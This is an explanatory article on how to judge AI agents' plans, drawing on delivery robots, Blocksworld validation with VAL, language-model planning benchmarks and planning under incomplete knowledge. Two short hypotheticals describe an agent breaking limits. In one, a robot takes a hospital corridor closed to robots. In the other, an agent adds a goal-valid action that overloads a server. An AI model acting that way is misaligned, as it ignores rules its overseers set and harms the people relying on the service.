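# Judging Whether an AI Agent's Multi-Step Plan Is Adequate

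## What it means to judge a plan

A plan is a course of several actions directed at a goal. Many artificial intelligence (AI) agents, meaning programs that pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one, work from a plan. People who run these agents often want to know whether a plan is adequate before the agent acts on it. The answer depends on the standard they use. Until someone names that standard, two people can agree on every fact about a plan and still disagree about whether to let it go ahead.

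### A parcel for Ward 6

Suppose a hospital pharmacist sets a delivery robot the goal of getting a parcel to Ward 6, on the third floor. The robot takes on the pharmacist's goal and forms this plan:

1. Pick up the parcel at the pharmacy.
2. Drive down the east corridor to the fire door.
3. Go through the fire door to the lift.
4. Ride the lift to the third floor.
5. Drive to the desk at Ward 6.
6. Put the parcel down.

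A *state* describes how things stand at one moment, in as much detail as the planning needs. Here it includes where the robot and the parcel are and whether the fire door is locked, but not the colour of the corridor. An *action* turns one state into another. *Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, 2010) defines an action's *precondition* as what determines the states in which an agent can execute it, and its *effect* as the result of executing it. For step 3, the precondition is that the robot is at the fire door and the door is unlocked, and the effect is that the robot is at the lift. The *goal* is also a condition on states, and any state with the parcel on the desk at Ward 6 satisfies it, wherever the robot is.

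In *Automated Planning and Acting*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2016) model actions with a function, $\gamma(s, a)$. Its value is the state that follows, according to the model, when the agent performs action $a$ in state $s$. The function is undefined where $a$ is impossible. One of their examples is a robot that must bring an object to another room. They also warn that any such model is an approximation, in which the designer balances accuracy against computing time and how easily people can understand the model.

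A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation. A delivery robot's policy might tell it to pick up a parcel waiting at the counter, call the porter at a locked door, and press the button for the addressee's floor in the lift. The robot could deliver parcels all day this way without ever representing a whole trip. Ghallab and colleagues draw a related contrast between two birds. One keeps a moving target in view by turning its eyes, head and body, which is purposeful but mostly reactive. The other drops stones into a pitcher until the water rises and it can reach a floating worm, so it has to work out how one action will help with a later one. An observer may not be able to tell a robot following a policy from one following a plan until something goes wrong, such as a locked door, which the policy covers and the six-step list does not.

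### Four ways for the plan to fail

If the fire door is locked and the robot has no means of unlocking it, steps 1 and 2 go well but step 3 is impossible. Steps 4 to 6 may be good actions, but the robot never reaches the states in which it could perform them. This failure concerns **whether the agent can carry the plan out**, which depends partly on timing. A door that is locked at nine does no harm if the porter opens it at five past and the robot arrives at ten past, or if an earlier step has the robot fetch the key. A plan is *executable* if each of its actions is possible when it is due.

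If the door were unlocked and the plan instead ended with the robot riding to the second floor and driving to the desk at Ward 4, the robot could perform every step, but the parcel would end up on the wrong desk. Judging a plan therefore also means asking **whether the plan reaches the goal**, in this case the pharmacist's. A plan is *valid* if, according to a stated model of the task, it can be executed and ends with the goal achieved. For a small enough task, a program can check validity step by step.

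Another version avoids the fire door. The robot leaves by the loading bay, drives round the outside of the building, waits for the goods lift and gets to Ward 6 two hours later. The direct trip takes six minutes. Both plans are valid, so the remaining question is **whether the plan is good enough**, which is a matter of degree. A judge needs a measure, such as time, and a limit that somebody has set on it, and neither is in the plan. Ghallab and colleagues deliberately leave the measure open, so their cost function can stand for money, time or anything else one might want to keep low. A plan can also be good enough without being the best. An eight-minute trip would probably be acceptable to the pharmacists even though six minutes was possible.

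Another version of the plan sends the robot through the corridor behind the operating theatres, which the hospital has closed to robots. The doors there open automatically and the lift is close by, so the parcel arrives in four minutes. The robot can carry out this plan, and it reaches the goal faster than any other plan would. But judging a plan also means asking **whether it respects what others require**, and this one does not, even if the robot has no record of the rule.

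A designer can manage with fewer than four questions by writing some requirements into the goal or the preconditions. If the goal includes a deadline ("the parcel is at Ward 6 by noon"), the two-hour route may miss the goal. If the preconditions include the hospital's rule, so that entering the theatre corridor counts as impossible, the four-minute route is no longer executable. This works well enough for requirements that the designer knows in advance and can state exactly, but it hides who required what. If the model shows the corridor as a wall, a robot that finds the doors open has found an error in its map and may as well drive through, whereas a corridor marked as forbidden stays forbidden when the doors are open. The verdict also leaves out any requirement that nobody thought to write into the model.

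The answers partly depend on one another, since a plan that the robot cannot carry out will not get the parcel to the ward. Whether the plan follows the rules depends less on the other answers. For example, a robot that stays at the counter breaks no rules but fails to deliver the parcel.

### The plan, its execution and its outcome

Someone can ask all four questions before the robot moves, and what the robot then does is a separate matter. Ghallab and colleagues describe planning as a search through predicted states, and acting as a continual comparison of the state the agent observes with the state it predicted. "Open the door" may be one step in a plan, but to carry it out the robot has to identify the type of door, move close to the knob, grasp it, turn it and pull. If the gripper slips, the delivery fails even though the plan may have been fine.

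A failure during execution is sometimes the plan's fault. If the designers know that the gripper slips on one door in three, a route with four doors is a poor plan, because they could have allowed for the slips. But some execution failures are little evidence against the plan. In surroundings that change by themselves, Ghallab and colleagues expect plans to fail if an agent follows them blindly to the end, since the first steps are usually more reliable than the rest. They regard replanning as normal. A robot that finds the lift broken and looks for another way up is working as it should, and the broken lift does not prove that the plan was bad when the robot set out.

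A plan's outcome can also mislead because it depends partly on luck. The robot whose plan takes it through a locked fire door may arrive just as a nurse is holding the door open, and so deliver the parcel despite a bad plan. A robot with a sound plan may fail to deliver because a fire alarm stops the lifts.

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome, even when they have every relevant fact. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 undergraduates descriptions of 15 medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each one, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation itself. His physician goes ahead with it. The students rated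 that decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same facts in both versions. Across all the matched pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good.

The sample of twenty students was small, and each student rated both versions of a case. Many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably shrank the effect. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 online participants, did not have participants rate both versions, and it found the bias again. Both experiments tested single decisions, but there is no obvious reason people would be fairer when judging a plan, which combines many decisions.

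Outcomes can still be useful as indirect evidence, and Baron and Hershey describe two such uses. First, when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that the danger was visible at the time. If the robot logs which doors it believed were unlocked and how sure it was, a stuck parcel adds nothing to the verdict on this morning's plan. Without a log, the stuck parcel is some evidence that the robot had reason to expect trouble. Second, the judge can roughly estimate the odds from outcomes in a series of similar cases. If robots get stuck at the fire door on ten mornings out of twelve, the plan for the thirteenth should use another route.

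### Whose plan, and by whose standard

"The robot's plan" is also ambiguous. The philosopher Michael Bratman observed that an agent's plan can mean an abstract structure, perhaps some sort of partial function from circumstances to actions, or a state of mind naturally described in terms of such a structure. Pollack quotes this remark in *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors* and calls the two senses the data-structure view and the mental-phenomenon view.

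Suppose the robot computes three routes to Ward 6, compares them and commits to one. Its memory holds three plans in the sense of structures, and anybody could check each of them for locked doors. In the other sense it has one plan, the one it is set on following. We can leave open whether a delivery robot has states of mind. It is enough that something in the machine records what it takes to be true and what it is set to do.

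An agent can have a plan in the state-of-mind sense even when the plan has no chance of working. Pollack gives the example of a caller who wants to find out how Kathy is feeling, believes she is in hospital, and intends to look up the number, ring and ask for her room. Kathy has already gone home, so the call will not reach her. The caller still has a plan, because having one depends on what the caller believes and intends. Bratman (1987) built a theory of intention on this sense of the word, in which intentions are elements of partial plans. On that theory, an agent can also go wrong by holding an incoherent plan, whatever the state of the world. Millgram, reviewing Bratman's 2018 essay collection *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, reports that Bratman takes a handful of requirements on plans to be part of what plans are.

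Plans also differ in whether anyone can read them. The six-step list is an *explicit plan*, which an observer can read directly. If the designers had instead trained a neural network to drive the robot without a list, any plan would be *implicit*, and an observer would have to infer it from the network's internal activity or the robot's movements. The observer may then infer the wrong plan and misjudge the robot. For example, someone who sees it turn towards the chapel may mark its plan down for a pointless detour when it has a second parcel for the chaplain. Explicit plans can be difficult to judge too. How much a written plan must spell out depends on whether its reader will execute it as a program or use it more like ordinary instructions. Agre and Chapman (1988) develop this contrast in *What are plans for?*. A porter, for instance, needs only "take this up to Ward 6". An agent can also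 write down one plan and act on another.

Standards differ in where they come from. An *internal standard* is a test drawn from the agent's own goals and beliefs. Suppose the robot has an old map that shows the fire door as unlocked. Its plan passes an internal standard because, given everything the robot has to go on, the six steps lead to Ward 6. An *external standard* is a test that the agent did not adopt, such as the facts it has wrong, its user's wishes or a rule that applies to it. The same plan fails when judged by the facts, because the door is locked. A plan can also fail an internal standard and pass an external one. Suppose the robot's records list the lift as out of order, but the robot plans to ride it anyway. The plan makes no sense given what the robot believes, but the records are a week old, the lift is running and the parcel arrives. The theatre corridor case needs a separate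 argument for why a rule that the robot never adopted should count against its plan.

The judge has the least to supply in the first case, block stacking, because the task description is complete, the plan is written down and a program can check it. Ghallab, Nau and colleagues (2025) grant in a later textbook that most real environments break at least one assumption of models that simple, so in the second case an agent must get to an airport before it knows all the facts. The next cases cover a plan that has to fit what the agent already intends, a plan that rests on a false belief, an agent that must decide when to reconsider, and agents that reach the goal by breaking a rule. The judge mostly knows what the plan is in all of these cases. In the last three, by contrast, a language model may write down a plan and not follow it, a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban states no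 plan, and an observer must infer what an agent intends from its behaviour alone.

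## A block-stacking plan checked step by step

Blocksworld is a toy problem that AI researchers have used for about fifty years. A robot arm moves blocks on a table, one at a time, until they stand in a requested arrangement. Only the arm moves the blocks, it never slips, and the planner has the location of every block. A short program can therefore determine exactly whether the arm can carry out a plan and whether the plan reaches the goal.

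### The task and its rules

Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, use the standard definition of a planning task, which has five parts:

$$\Pi = \langle S, \mathcal{A}, \gamma, s_0, G \rangle$$

Here $S$ is the set of possible states, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, $s_0$ is the start state and $G$ is the set of goal states. The transition function $\gamma$ is the one from the parcel example and is undefined where an action is impossible.

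To check a plan $a_1, \ldots, a_T$, a program starts from $s_0$ and computes each later state using $s_t = \gamma(s_{t-1}, a_t)$. The plan is executable if $\gamma$ is defined at every step, and valid if it is executable and the last state, $s_T$, belongs to $G$. A task is *solvable* if it has a valid plan.

In Blocksworld, a state is a list of facts, and any fact missing from the list counts as false. Gerald Sussman described the best-known Blocksworld problem. At the start, block C is on block A, and A and B are on the table. The start state also includes the facts that B and C are *clear*, meaning that nothing is on top of them, and that the arm is empty. The goal is to have A on B and B on C.

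The arm has four actions. It can pick up a block from the table or unstack a block from another block, and in both cases the arm must be empty and the block clear. It can put the block it holds down on the table, or stack it on another block that is clear. Each action deletes some facts and adds others. Unstacking C from A, for example, deletes the facts that C is on A, that C is clear and that the arm is empty. It adds the facts that the arm holds C and that A is clear. (A block in the arm doesn't count as clear, so the arm can't put anything on it.)

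### A plan that works

This plan solves Sussman's problem in six actions:

| Step | Action | What must be true first | Where things are afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | | C on A; A and B on the table; arm empty |
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is on A; C is clear; arm is empty | A and B on the table; arm holds C |
| 2 | Put down C | Arm holds C | A, B and C on the table; arm empty |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is on the table; B is clear; arm is empty | A and C on the table; arm holds B |
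| 4 | Stack B on C | Arm holds B; C is clear | B on C; A and C on the table; arm empty |
| 5 | Pick up A | A is on the table; A is clear; arm is empty | B on C; C on the table; arm holds A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Arm holds A; B is clear | A on B; B on C; C on the table; arm empty |

Checking the plan means looking up fourteen preconditions and two goal conditions, each in the state that the previous row produced. All sixteen hold, so the plan is valid.

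The plan is also as short as a valid plan can be. A and B both have to move because the goal puts each of them on another block, and C has to move because it is on top of A. Each move takes two actions, so three moves take at least six.

### Two plans that fail

Suppose a planner decides to stack A on B before moving B onto C. It unstacks C, puts C down, picks up A, stacks A on B, picks up B and stacks B on C. These are the same six actions in another order, but the plan is not executable because step 5 is impossible. By then A is on B, so B isn't clear and the arm can't pick it up. Someone reading the list quickly might well approve it anyway, since the arm can do each of these things at some point and the last step involves the right blocks.

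A planner could avoid that mistake by moving A out of the way again. After stacking A on B at step 4, it unstacks A at step 5, puts A on the table, picks up B and stacks B on C. The arm can perform all eight actions, so the plan is executable. But it is not valid, because the definition requires both parts of the goal to be true in the final state, and at the end B is on C but A is on the table. A checker that ticked off each part of the goal when it first came true would wrongly accept this plan.

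Starting with the other half of the goal doesn't help. The arm can stack B on C immediately, but C is still on A, so A ends up under two blocks. Sussman's problem became famous because many planners of the early 1970s split a goal into parts and finished one part before starting the next, and here both orders lead to undoing work. The six-action plan mixes the two parts. It first clears A so that A can later go on B, then puts B on C, and finally puts A on B.

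### Recording why each step is there

A list of actions is enough to decide whether a plan works, but recording what each step is for helps to explain the answer or fix a faulty plan. A *causal link* records this by naming a step, a fact that step makes true, and a later step that needs the fact. Austin Tate introduced causal links in a 1970s planner called NONLIN. Planners that use them usually treat the start state as an extra step that supplies all the initial facts, and the goal as an extra step that needs the goal conditions.

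The six-action plan has sixteen causal links, one for each precondition and goal condition. Some of them are:

- unstack C from A → *A is clear* → pick up A
- put down C → *C is clear* → stack B on C
- stack B on C → *arm is empty* → pick up A
- start → *B is clear* → pick up B

A step *threatens* a link if it makes the fact false and could come between the step that supplies the fact and the step that needs it. In the faulty order above, stacking A on B threatens the last link on the list because B is then no longer clear when the arm tries to pick it up. A planner can remove a threat by moving the threatening step before the supplier or after the step that needs the fact. Here the supplier is the start, and nothing can come before the start, so stacking A on B has to come after picking up B.

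That change leaves the arm picking up A and then B with nothing in between, which is also impossible, because picking up B requires "arm is empty" to be true and picking up A makes it false. So picking up A also has to move later, to after B is stacked on C, which empties the arm again. The planner therefore reached the six-action plan by moving two steps, without having to reconsider what to do with C.

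Links would be just as useful if other people could touch the blocks. If someone puts a cup on A while the arm is holding B, that breaks only the link that supplies "A is clear" to step 5. The arm can still stack B on C, and the planner only has to find a way to clear A again.

Causal links don't show whether a plan is wasteful, though. Adding two actions, picking up A and stacking it on B, would turn the failed eight-action plan into a valid plan of ten. Every step in that plan supplies something that a later step needs. For example, stacking A on B the first time makes it possible to unstack A from B. A judge has to compare the plan with a shorter one to see that four actions are unnecessary. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues score valid plans by dividing the length of the shortest valid plan by the tested plan's length, which here gives 6/10, or 0.6.

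### VAL, a program that checks plans

Plans for realistic tasks can have hundreds of steps, so researchers use software to check them. The usual tool is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox describe in *VAL* (2004). It reads tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a notation proposed as a common standard in 1998. One PDDL file lists the possible actions with their preconditions and effects, and another lists the objects, the start state and the goal. VAL's developers built it for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans from the competing programs.

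VAL applies the actions one at a time, prints the facts that each one adds and deletes, and checks the goal at the end. If a step is impossible, it reports the number of the first such step and the preconditions that don't hold. For the faulty order above, it would report step 5 and the unmet precondition that B is clear. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues built their test environment on VAL and show a similar message from a task in which an agent tries to switch off a computer server that is still carrying traffic. The message identifies the action and shows that the server's load is 1 when it should be 0.

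Howey and colleagues also extended VAL to give human planners advice on repairing flawed plans. They were working on a space operations project in which people wrote the plans, partly because the goals were too complicated for any planning language. VAL checked whatever part of the task PDDL could express.

Some conditions must hold throughout an action, so checking the state before and after it isn't enough. A spacecraft's battery, for example, drains and charges continuously, and its charge must always stay above a minimum. Howey and colleagues give $t^4 - 3t + 1 > 0$ for times $t$ between 0 and 3 as an example of a condition VAL may have to verify. The expression equals 1 at $t = 0$ and 73 at $t = 3$, so the condition holds at both ends, but it fails at $t = 1$, where the expression equals −1. A checker that looked only at the ends would miss this, so VAL has to check whether the curve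 crosses zero anywhere in between. That is hard for arbitrary functions, and Howey and colleagues had to restrict the kinds of change that a task can include.

A separate checker is also useful because planner developers may interpret PDDL differently. Even a proof that a planner returns only valid plans depends on its developers' interpretation, as Howey and colleagues point out. Running every planner's output through VAL applies the same interpretation to all of them, though it may not be exactly the right one. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) observe that VAL's code contains many optimisations for speed, which make it hard to tell whether it matches the intended meaning of PDDL. A mistake there could lead VAL to accept a bad plan or reject a good one.

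### Showing that no plan exists

VAL checks one plan at a time, so if it rejects a plan, another may still work. Proving the task unsolvable requires showing that no possible sequence of actions works.

In a small world, a program can list every state that the arm can reach from the start and check whether any of them meets the goal. With three blocks and one arm, there are only 22 states, 13 with the arm empty and 9 with the arm holding a block. Listing every state soon becomes impractical as blocks are added, since ten blocks have nearly 59 million arrangements even when the arm is empty.

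A proof can sometimes show faster that no plan exists. Suppose the goal were a circular tower, with A on B, B on C and C on A. To complete the circle, the arm would have to place a block that already had another block on top of it. This is impossible because the arm can only lift clear blocks and can't put anything on a block while holding it. The general method is to find a property that the start state has, that every action preserves and that no goal state has. In this case, the property is that the blocks don't form a circle. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues note that automated planning has formal certificates of unsolvability, which let others check a planner's claim that no plan exists.

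An agent needs to be able to find plans and to recognise when a task is hopeless. If it can't recognise a hopeless task, it will keep trying to build the circular tower until it runs out of time.

### Plans written by language models

A large language model can write a plan directly from a task description, without searching through states as a classical planner does. This process does not guarantee that the plan is valid, so researchers have used validators to measure how often such plans are valid.

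The early results were poor. In 2023 Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues released PlanBench, a set of planning tasks for testing language models. Its Blocksworld tasks are small, with at most five blocks and solutions that need no more than 16 steps. According to Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' summary of this work, the models' plans often looked plausible but failed validation, especially when the researchers replaced the names of actions and objects with uninformative ones. Later studies found that models made their plans worse when they critiqued them without help, but feedback from a sound external checker improved the plans. Models were particularly bad at recognising unsolvable tasks. OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model trained to reason at length before answering, recognised only 27% of those it was given in Blocksworld.

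Some newer models do far better on the same collection. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran several of them on PlanBench's Mystery Blocksworld tasks, which disguise the names. GPT-5.4 solved 33.3% when prompted directly, and Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0%. These figures are less reliable than a validator's would be, because another language model judged the answers against reference solutions.

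*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports a much harder test. A 2026 revision adds results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers generated 360 new tasks, 45 for each of eight task types from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that the models couldn't have seen the answers in training. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks. Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other types of task and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each task and no tools, and VAL checked the result. For comparison, the researchers ran three classical planners, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

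They then repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string. This makes no difference to a classical planner, which only uses the structure of the task. A language model, however, loses any help it was getting from words like "stack" and "truck". The numbers of tasks solved, out of 360, were:

| Model or planner | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
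| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The best language model solved only 11 more tasks than the best classical planner, and the results varied a lot by type of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu by 44 to 23 on a sandwich-making task and by 45 to 30 on one about collecting spanners, but lost by 16 to 31 on planetary rovers and by 36 to 45 on running a lift. Someone who chose the best of the three classical planners for each type would have solved at least 253 tasks. Luck probably affected the totals too, because the models had one attempt per task. Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld tasks with random names than with ordinary ones.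 Still, the change from GPT-3.5's zero is far too large for luck to explain.

With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer tasks, a drop of 5.7%, compared with 26% for GPT-5 and 41% for DeepSeek-R1. In its written reasoning, Gemini regularly identified four of the eight task types, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone. But it solved seven fewer tasks across those four types and seven fewer across the four it never identified. If it had mainly been recalling familiar problems, it should have done noticeably worse on the types it didn't recognise.

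These plans could be very long, such as GPT-5's valid 1,729-step plan for one of the lift tasks. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and built the towers from scratch, which always works but can take more moves than necessary. The test accepted any valid plan, but Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one. Classical planners also need much less computing power. They use a single processor core and typically finish within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory.

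### Older models, and tasks with no solution

All 360 of those tasks were written in PDDL, and the test didn't measure whether a model could recognise a task that had no solution. In October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues addressed both points with 50 tasks in ordinary English, ten of them unsolvable. They kept a hidden PDDL version of each task for checking the answers. They chose GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite because they wanted to test prompting methods designed for models without built-in reasoning. These models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are well behind current ones, so the results are poor evidence about what an agent can do in late 2026. The researchers' way of separating different kinds of failure would still work for any model.

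The study consisted of 1,800 runs. In the 1,200 *offline* runs, the model had to write a complete plan or declare the task unsolvable. In the 600 *online* runs, it worked as an agent, choosing one action at a time. The online agent could look at the current state at any time, but an impossible action ended the run.

The best offline result came from GPT-4o with an instruction to reason step by step. It solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks, or 78%. Of the plans that failed, 89% had an impossible step, like the faulty six-action plan for Sussman's problem. Plans that ran to the end but missed the goal, like the eight-action plan, were much rarer. The proportions depended on the model, though. When Flash-Lite answered without special prompting, 45% of its plans for solvable tasks were executable but only 25% reached the goal. A benchmark that reported only the 25% would not show that Flash-Lite's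 plans often failed without breaking a rule.

Online, the best result was 40%, again from GPT-4o. This drop is surprising because the online version is never harder. An agent could use four calls to collect the task description, write the same plan it would have written offline, and then carry it out one action at a time. The researchers prove that this strategy does at least as well as the offline plan if the agent has enough calls, and every successful offline plan was short enough to fit within the available calls. The environment therefore can't be the cause of the drop.

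The agents also made little use of their one advantage over offline planners, the ability to look at the current state. They looked before only 7.3% of their actions, and in 58% of the runs in which they acted at all, they never looked. That explains why they gained nothing from working online, but not why they did worse than offline planners. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the more likely cause is that the agents committed to individual actions before working out a whole plan. This seems plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately.

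Adding a second model call to review each action didn't help. On solvable tasks, impossible actions ended 66% of runs with this critic and 67% without it. The critic saw the same history as the agent and couldn't inspect the state, so it had little chance of detecting when the agent was wrong about where things were. The researchers recommend replacing the critic with a validator that can block an impossible action before the agent performs it.

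The models recognised that a task was unsolvable in only 32 of 360 runs (8.9%), and 13 of those successes came from offline runs on a single task in which a robot has no free gripper and so can't pick anything up. In the offline runs, no model recognised an unsolvable Blocksworld task. The models wrongly called a task unsolvable in only one of 1,440 runs on solvable tasks. They tried to produce a plan for almost every task, whether or not it was solvable, and a test with only solvable tasks would not have revealed this.

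The study used only 50 tasks and ran each combination of model and method once, so small differences mean little. None of the differences between prompting methods remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The low rate of recognising unsolvable tasks is a more reliable finding, since it held for all four models and every method.

### When the model of the task is wrong

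Both studies rely on a validator, which checks a plan against the PDDL files. If C were glued to A, VAL would still accept the six-action plan as long as the files didn't mention the glue.

This matters more when a language model writes the files. La Malfa and colleagues built a system in which language models translate a request into PDDL and a classical planner finds the plan. On one set of disguised delivery tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 7.3% to 100%. But the planner's guarantee only covers the PDDL that the language model wrote. If the language model left out the rule that the arm can only lift clear blocks, the planner might pull A out from under C and return a shorter plan that is valid according to the files but that the arm can't carry out.

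People leave gaps as well. One of the tasks in Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' study has two servers, both running a search service. The goal in the PDDL file is for the first server to be on, with all the traffic assigned to it, and the second to be off. The shortest valid plan takes four actions, which move the traffic across and switch off the second server. Under the rules, an agent can't switch off a server that is carrying traffic, but it can stop the search service on one. So an agent could add a fifth action that stops the search service on the first server, and the plan would still be valid, because every action is possible and the final state matches the goal in the file.

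All the traffic would then be on a server that couldn't handle it. The English description that online agents receive requires the servers to be running search, so anyone who read it would call the plan a failure. The designers could fix this by adding one line to the goal, but VAL can't detect that the line is missing because it reads only the file.

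## The airport plan: acting before the facts are known

The planner in Blocksworld has a complete description of the table before the arm moves, but most agents have to start with incomplete information. Levesque (1996), in *What Is Planning in the Presence of Sensing?*, asks what a correct plan is when an agent must find out some of the facts along the way. One of his examples is a traveller who has to catch a flight but doesn't know which gate it leaves from. A screen at the airport shows the gate, but she can't see the screen from home.

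### A sequence that works, but which one?

Suppose the airport has two gates, A and B. At the airport the traveller can look at the screen or walk to either gate. Once at a gate, all she can do is board the plane parked there. Before leaving home she could settle on either of these sequences:

- Go to the airport, walk to gate A and board.
- Go to the airport, walk to gate B and board.

She can perform every step of both. On any given day exactly one of them puts her on the right plane, and a validator such as VAL would pass that one if its task file recorded the gate. The traveller doesn't have that information. So for each gate the flight might use, some sequence gets her on board, but no sequence gets her on board whichever gate the flight uses. With $w$ for a way things might be and $p$ for a sequence of actions, this statement is true:

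$$\forall w\, \exists p\; \mathrm{Works}(p, w)$$

This one, which she needs, is false:

$$\exists p\, \forall w\; \mathrm{Works}(p, w)$$

A judge who has seen the screen may say that "walk to gate B" is a good plan, and judged by the facts it is, but given what the traveller knows, it is a guess. Adding "look at the screen" to either sequence doesn't help, because in a fixed sequence her next step is the same whatever the screen shows.

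### Plans with branches

The obvious plan is to go to the airport, look at the screen, walk to gate A if the screen shows A and to gate B otherwise, and board. The traveller can tell before leaving home that this plan will work in either case.

Levesque treats plans like this as small programs. Besides ordinary actions, they can contain *sensing actions*, which give the agent one of two results, such as "A" or "B". The programs can sequence actions, branch on a sensing result and loop. *Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus* (Lespérance, Levesque and colleagues, 2000) explains that Levesque designed the language for a very simple executor, which neither reasons about the world nor remembers sensor readings. It can branch only on the result of the sensing action it has just performed. As a result, an agent always knows how to execute any plan in the language. Lin and Levesque (1998),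 in *What robots can do*, proved that even with this restriction, programs in the language are enough for any goal that an agent can effectively achieve.

Levesque's correctness condition is that the agent knows at the outset that the plan will lead to a situation where the goal holds. Belle (2018), in *On Plans With Loops and Noise*, restates it in a form that comes, slightly simplified, to this:

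$$\forall s\,\bigl[K(s, S_0) \rightarrow \exists s'\,\bigl(\mathrm{Run}(r, s, s') \wedge \mathrm{Goal}(s')\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $S_0$ is the actual starting situation, and $K(s, S_0)$ means that in $S_0$ the agent can't rule out being in $s$. $\mathrm{Run}(r, s, s')$ means that executing plan $r$ from $s$ ends in $s'$. So the plan has to reach the goal from every starting situation the agent can't rule out. The traveller can't rule out either gate, and the branching plan passes for both. A plan in which she looks at the screen twice also passes, since the condition allows unnecessary steps.

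In a richer language, an agent could satisfy this formula with a plan it can't follow. Lespérance and colleagues imagine an agent who knows that one of two doors hides a treasure and the other a monster. The plan "If the treasure is behind door 1, go through door 1, otherwise go through door 2" reaches the treasure in both cases, but the agent can't tell which branch to take unless it can first look through a window in one of the doors. "Go through the door to the treasure" has the same defect. A general account therefore needs an explicit requirement that **the agent knows at every step what to do next**, as well as the requirement that **it knows the goal will be reached**.

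*On sensing and off-line interpreting in GOLOG* (Lakemeyer, 1999) adds shopping to the airport example. The traveller wants a newspaper and a coffee, and prefers to buy the coffee at the gate if the gate number is 90 or higher and before walking there if it is lower. GOLOG, a programming language for robots, normally works out one complete sequence of actions before the robot starts. It fails here because the order of the coffee and the walk depends on the gate number shown on the screen. Lakemeyer's extension produces a tree of actions instead. The traveller looks at the screen and buys the newspaper before reaching the branch, so she has to remember the gate number, which Levesque's simple executor couldn't do. The extension accepts a branch only if the agent will know whether its condition is true when it reaches the branch.

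Whether an agent knows what to do next also depends on how well it can reason. Lespérance and colleagues compare an executor that looks ahead with one that picks arbitrarily whenever the plan leaves a choice open. The plan "Look through the window, then pick a door so that you end up at the treasure" is enough for the first executor, but the second may pick the door that leads to the monster. An extreme example is the plan "until you know you have reached the goal, do something". A sufficiently clever agent knows how to execute that plan whenever it can reach the goal at all, so a judge who accepted every plan the agent knew how to execute would have nothing left to assess.

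### The combination of a safe

The idea that a plan needs information as well as physical means goes back to Robert Moore, who published *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action* (Moore, 1977) and finished a thesis on the subject in 1979. Until then, most planning research assumed the agent knew everything relevant. In *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action*, Moore (1985) argues that an agent must consider both whether a plan's physical prerequisites hold and whether it has all the information needed to carry the plan out. Son and Baral (2001) credit him with what they believe was the first formal treatment of sensing actions.

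Take a safe whose combination the agent does not know. Its hands can turn the dial to any number, and one particular series of numbers will open the door. Still, the agent can't follow the plan "dial the combination". It knows that the safe has a combination:

$$\mathrm{Know}(\exists c\;\; \mathit{combination} = c)$$

To follow the plan, it needs to know of some particular number that this is the combination:

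$$\exists c\;\; \mathrm{Know}(\mathit{combination} = c)$$

In Moore's logic, an agent knows something if it is true in every possible world that fits the agent's information. Each of those worlds has a combination, so the upper formula is true, but the combination differs between worlds, so the lower formula is false. If the agent reads the combination off a slip of paper, only worlds with that combination remain, and both formulas are true. In the same way, when the traveller reads her gate on the screen, only worlds with that gate remain.

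A *knowledge precondition* is something an agent must know to carry out an action or plan. Other plans for reaching the same goal may not require it. If a safe's combination is three numbers from 0 to 99, an agent can open the safe without knowing the combination by dialling all one million possibilities and trying the handle after each. At ten seconds per combination, that takes up to 116 days. A judge who finds that an agent lacks some information has therefore ruled out only the plans that depend on it, and there may be a slower plan that doesn't.

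### When nobody knows how many steps it will take

A plan needs a loop, not only branches, if the agent must repeat an action an unknown number of times. The usual example is felling a tree of unknown thickness. Any fixed number of chops may be too few, but an agent that looks at the tree after each chop and stops when it is down will eventually succeed.

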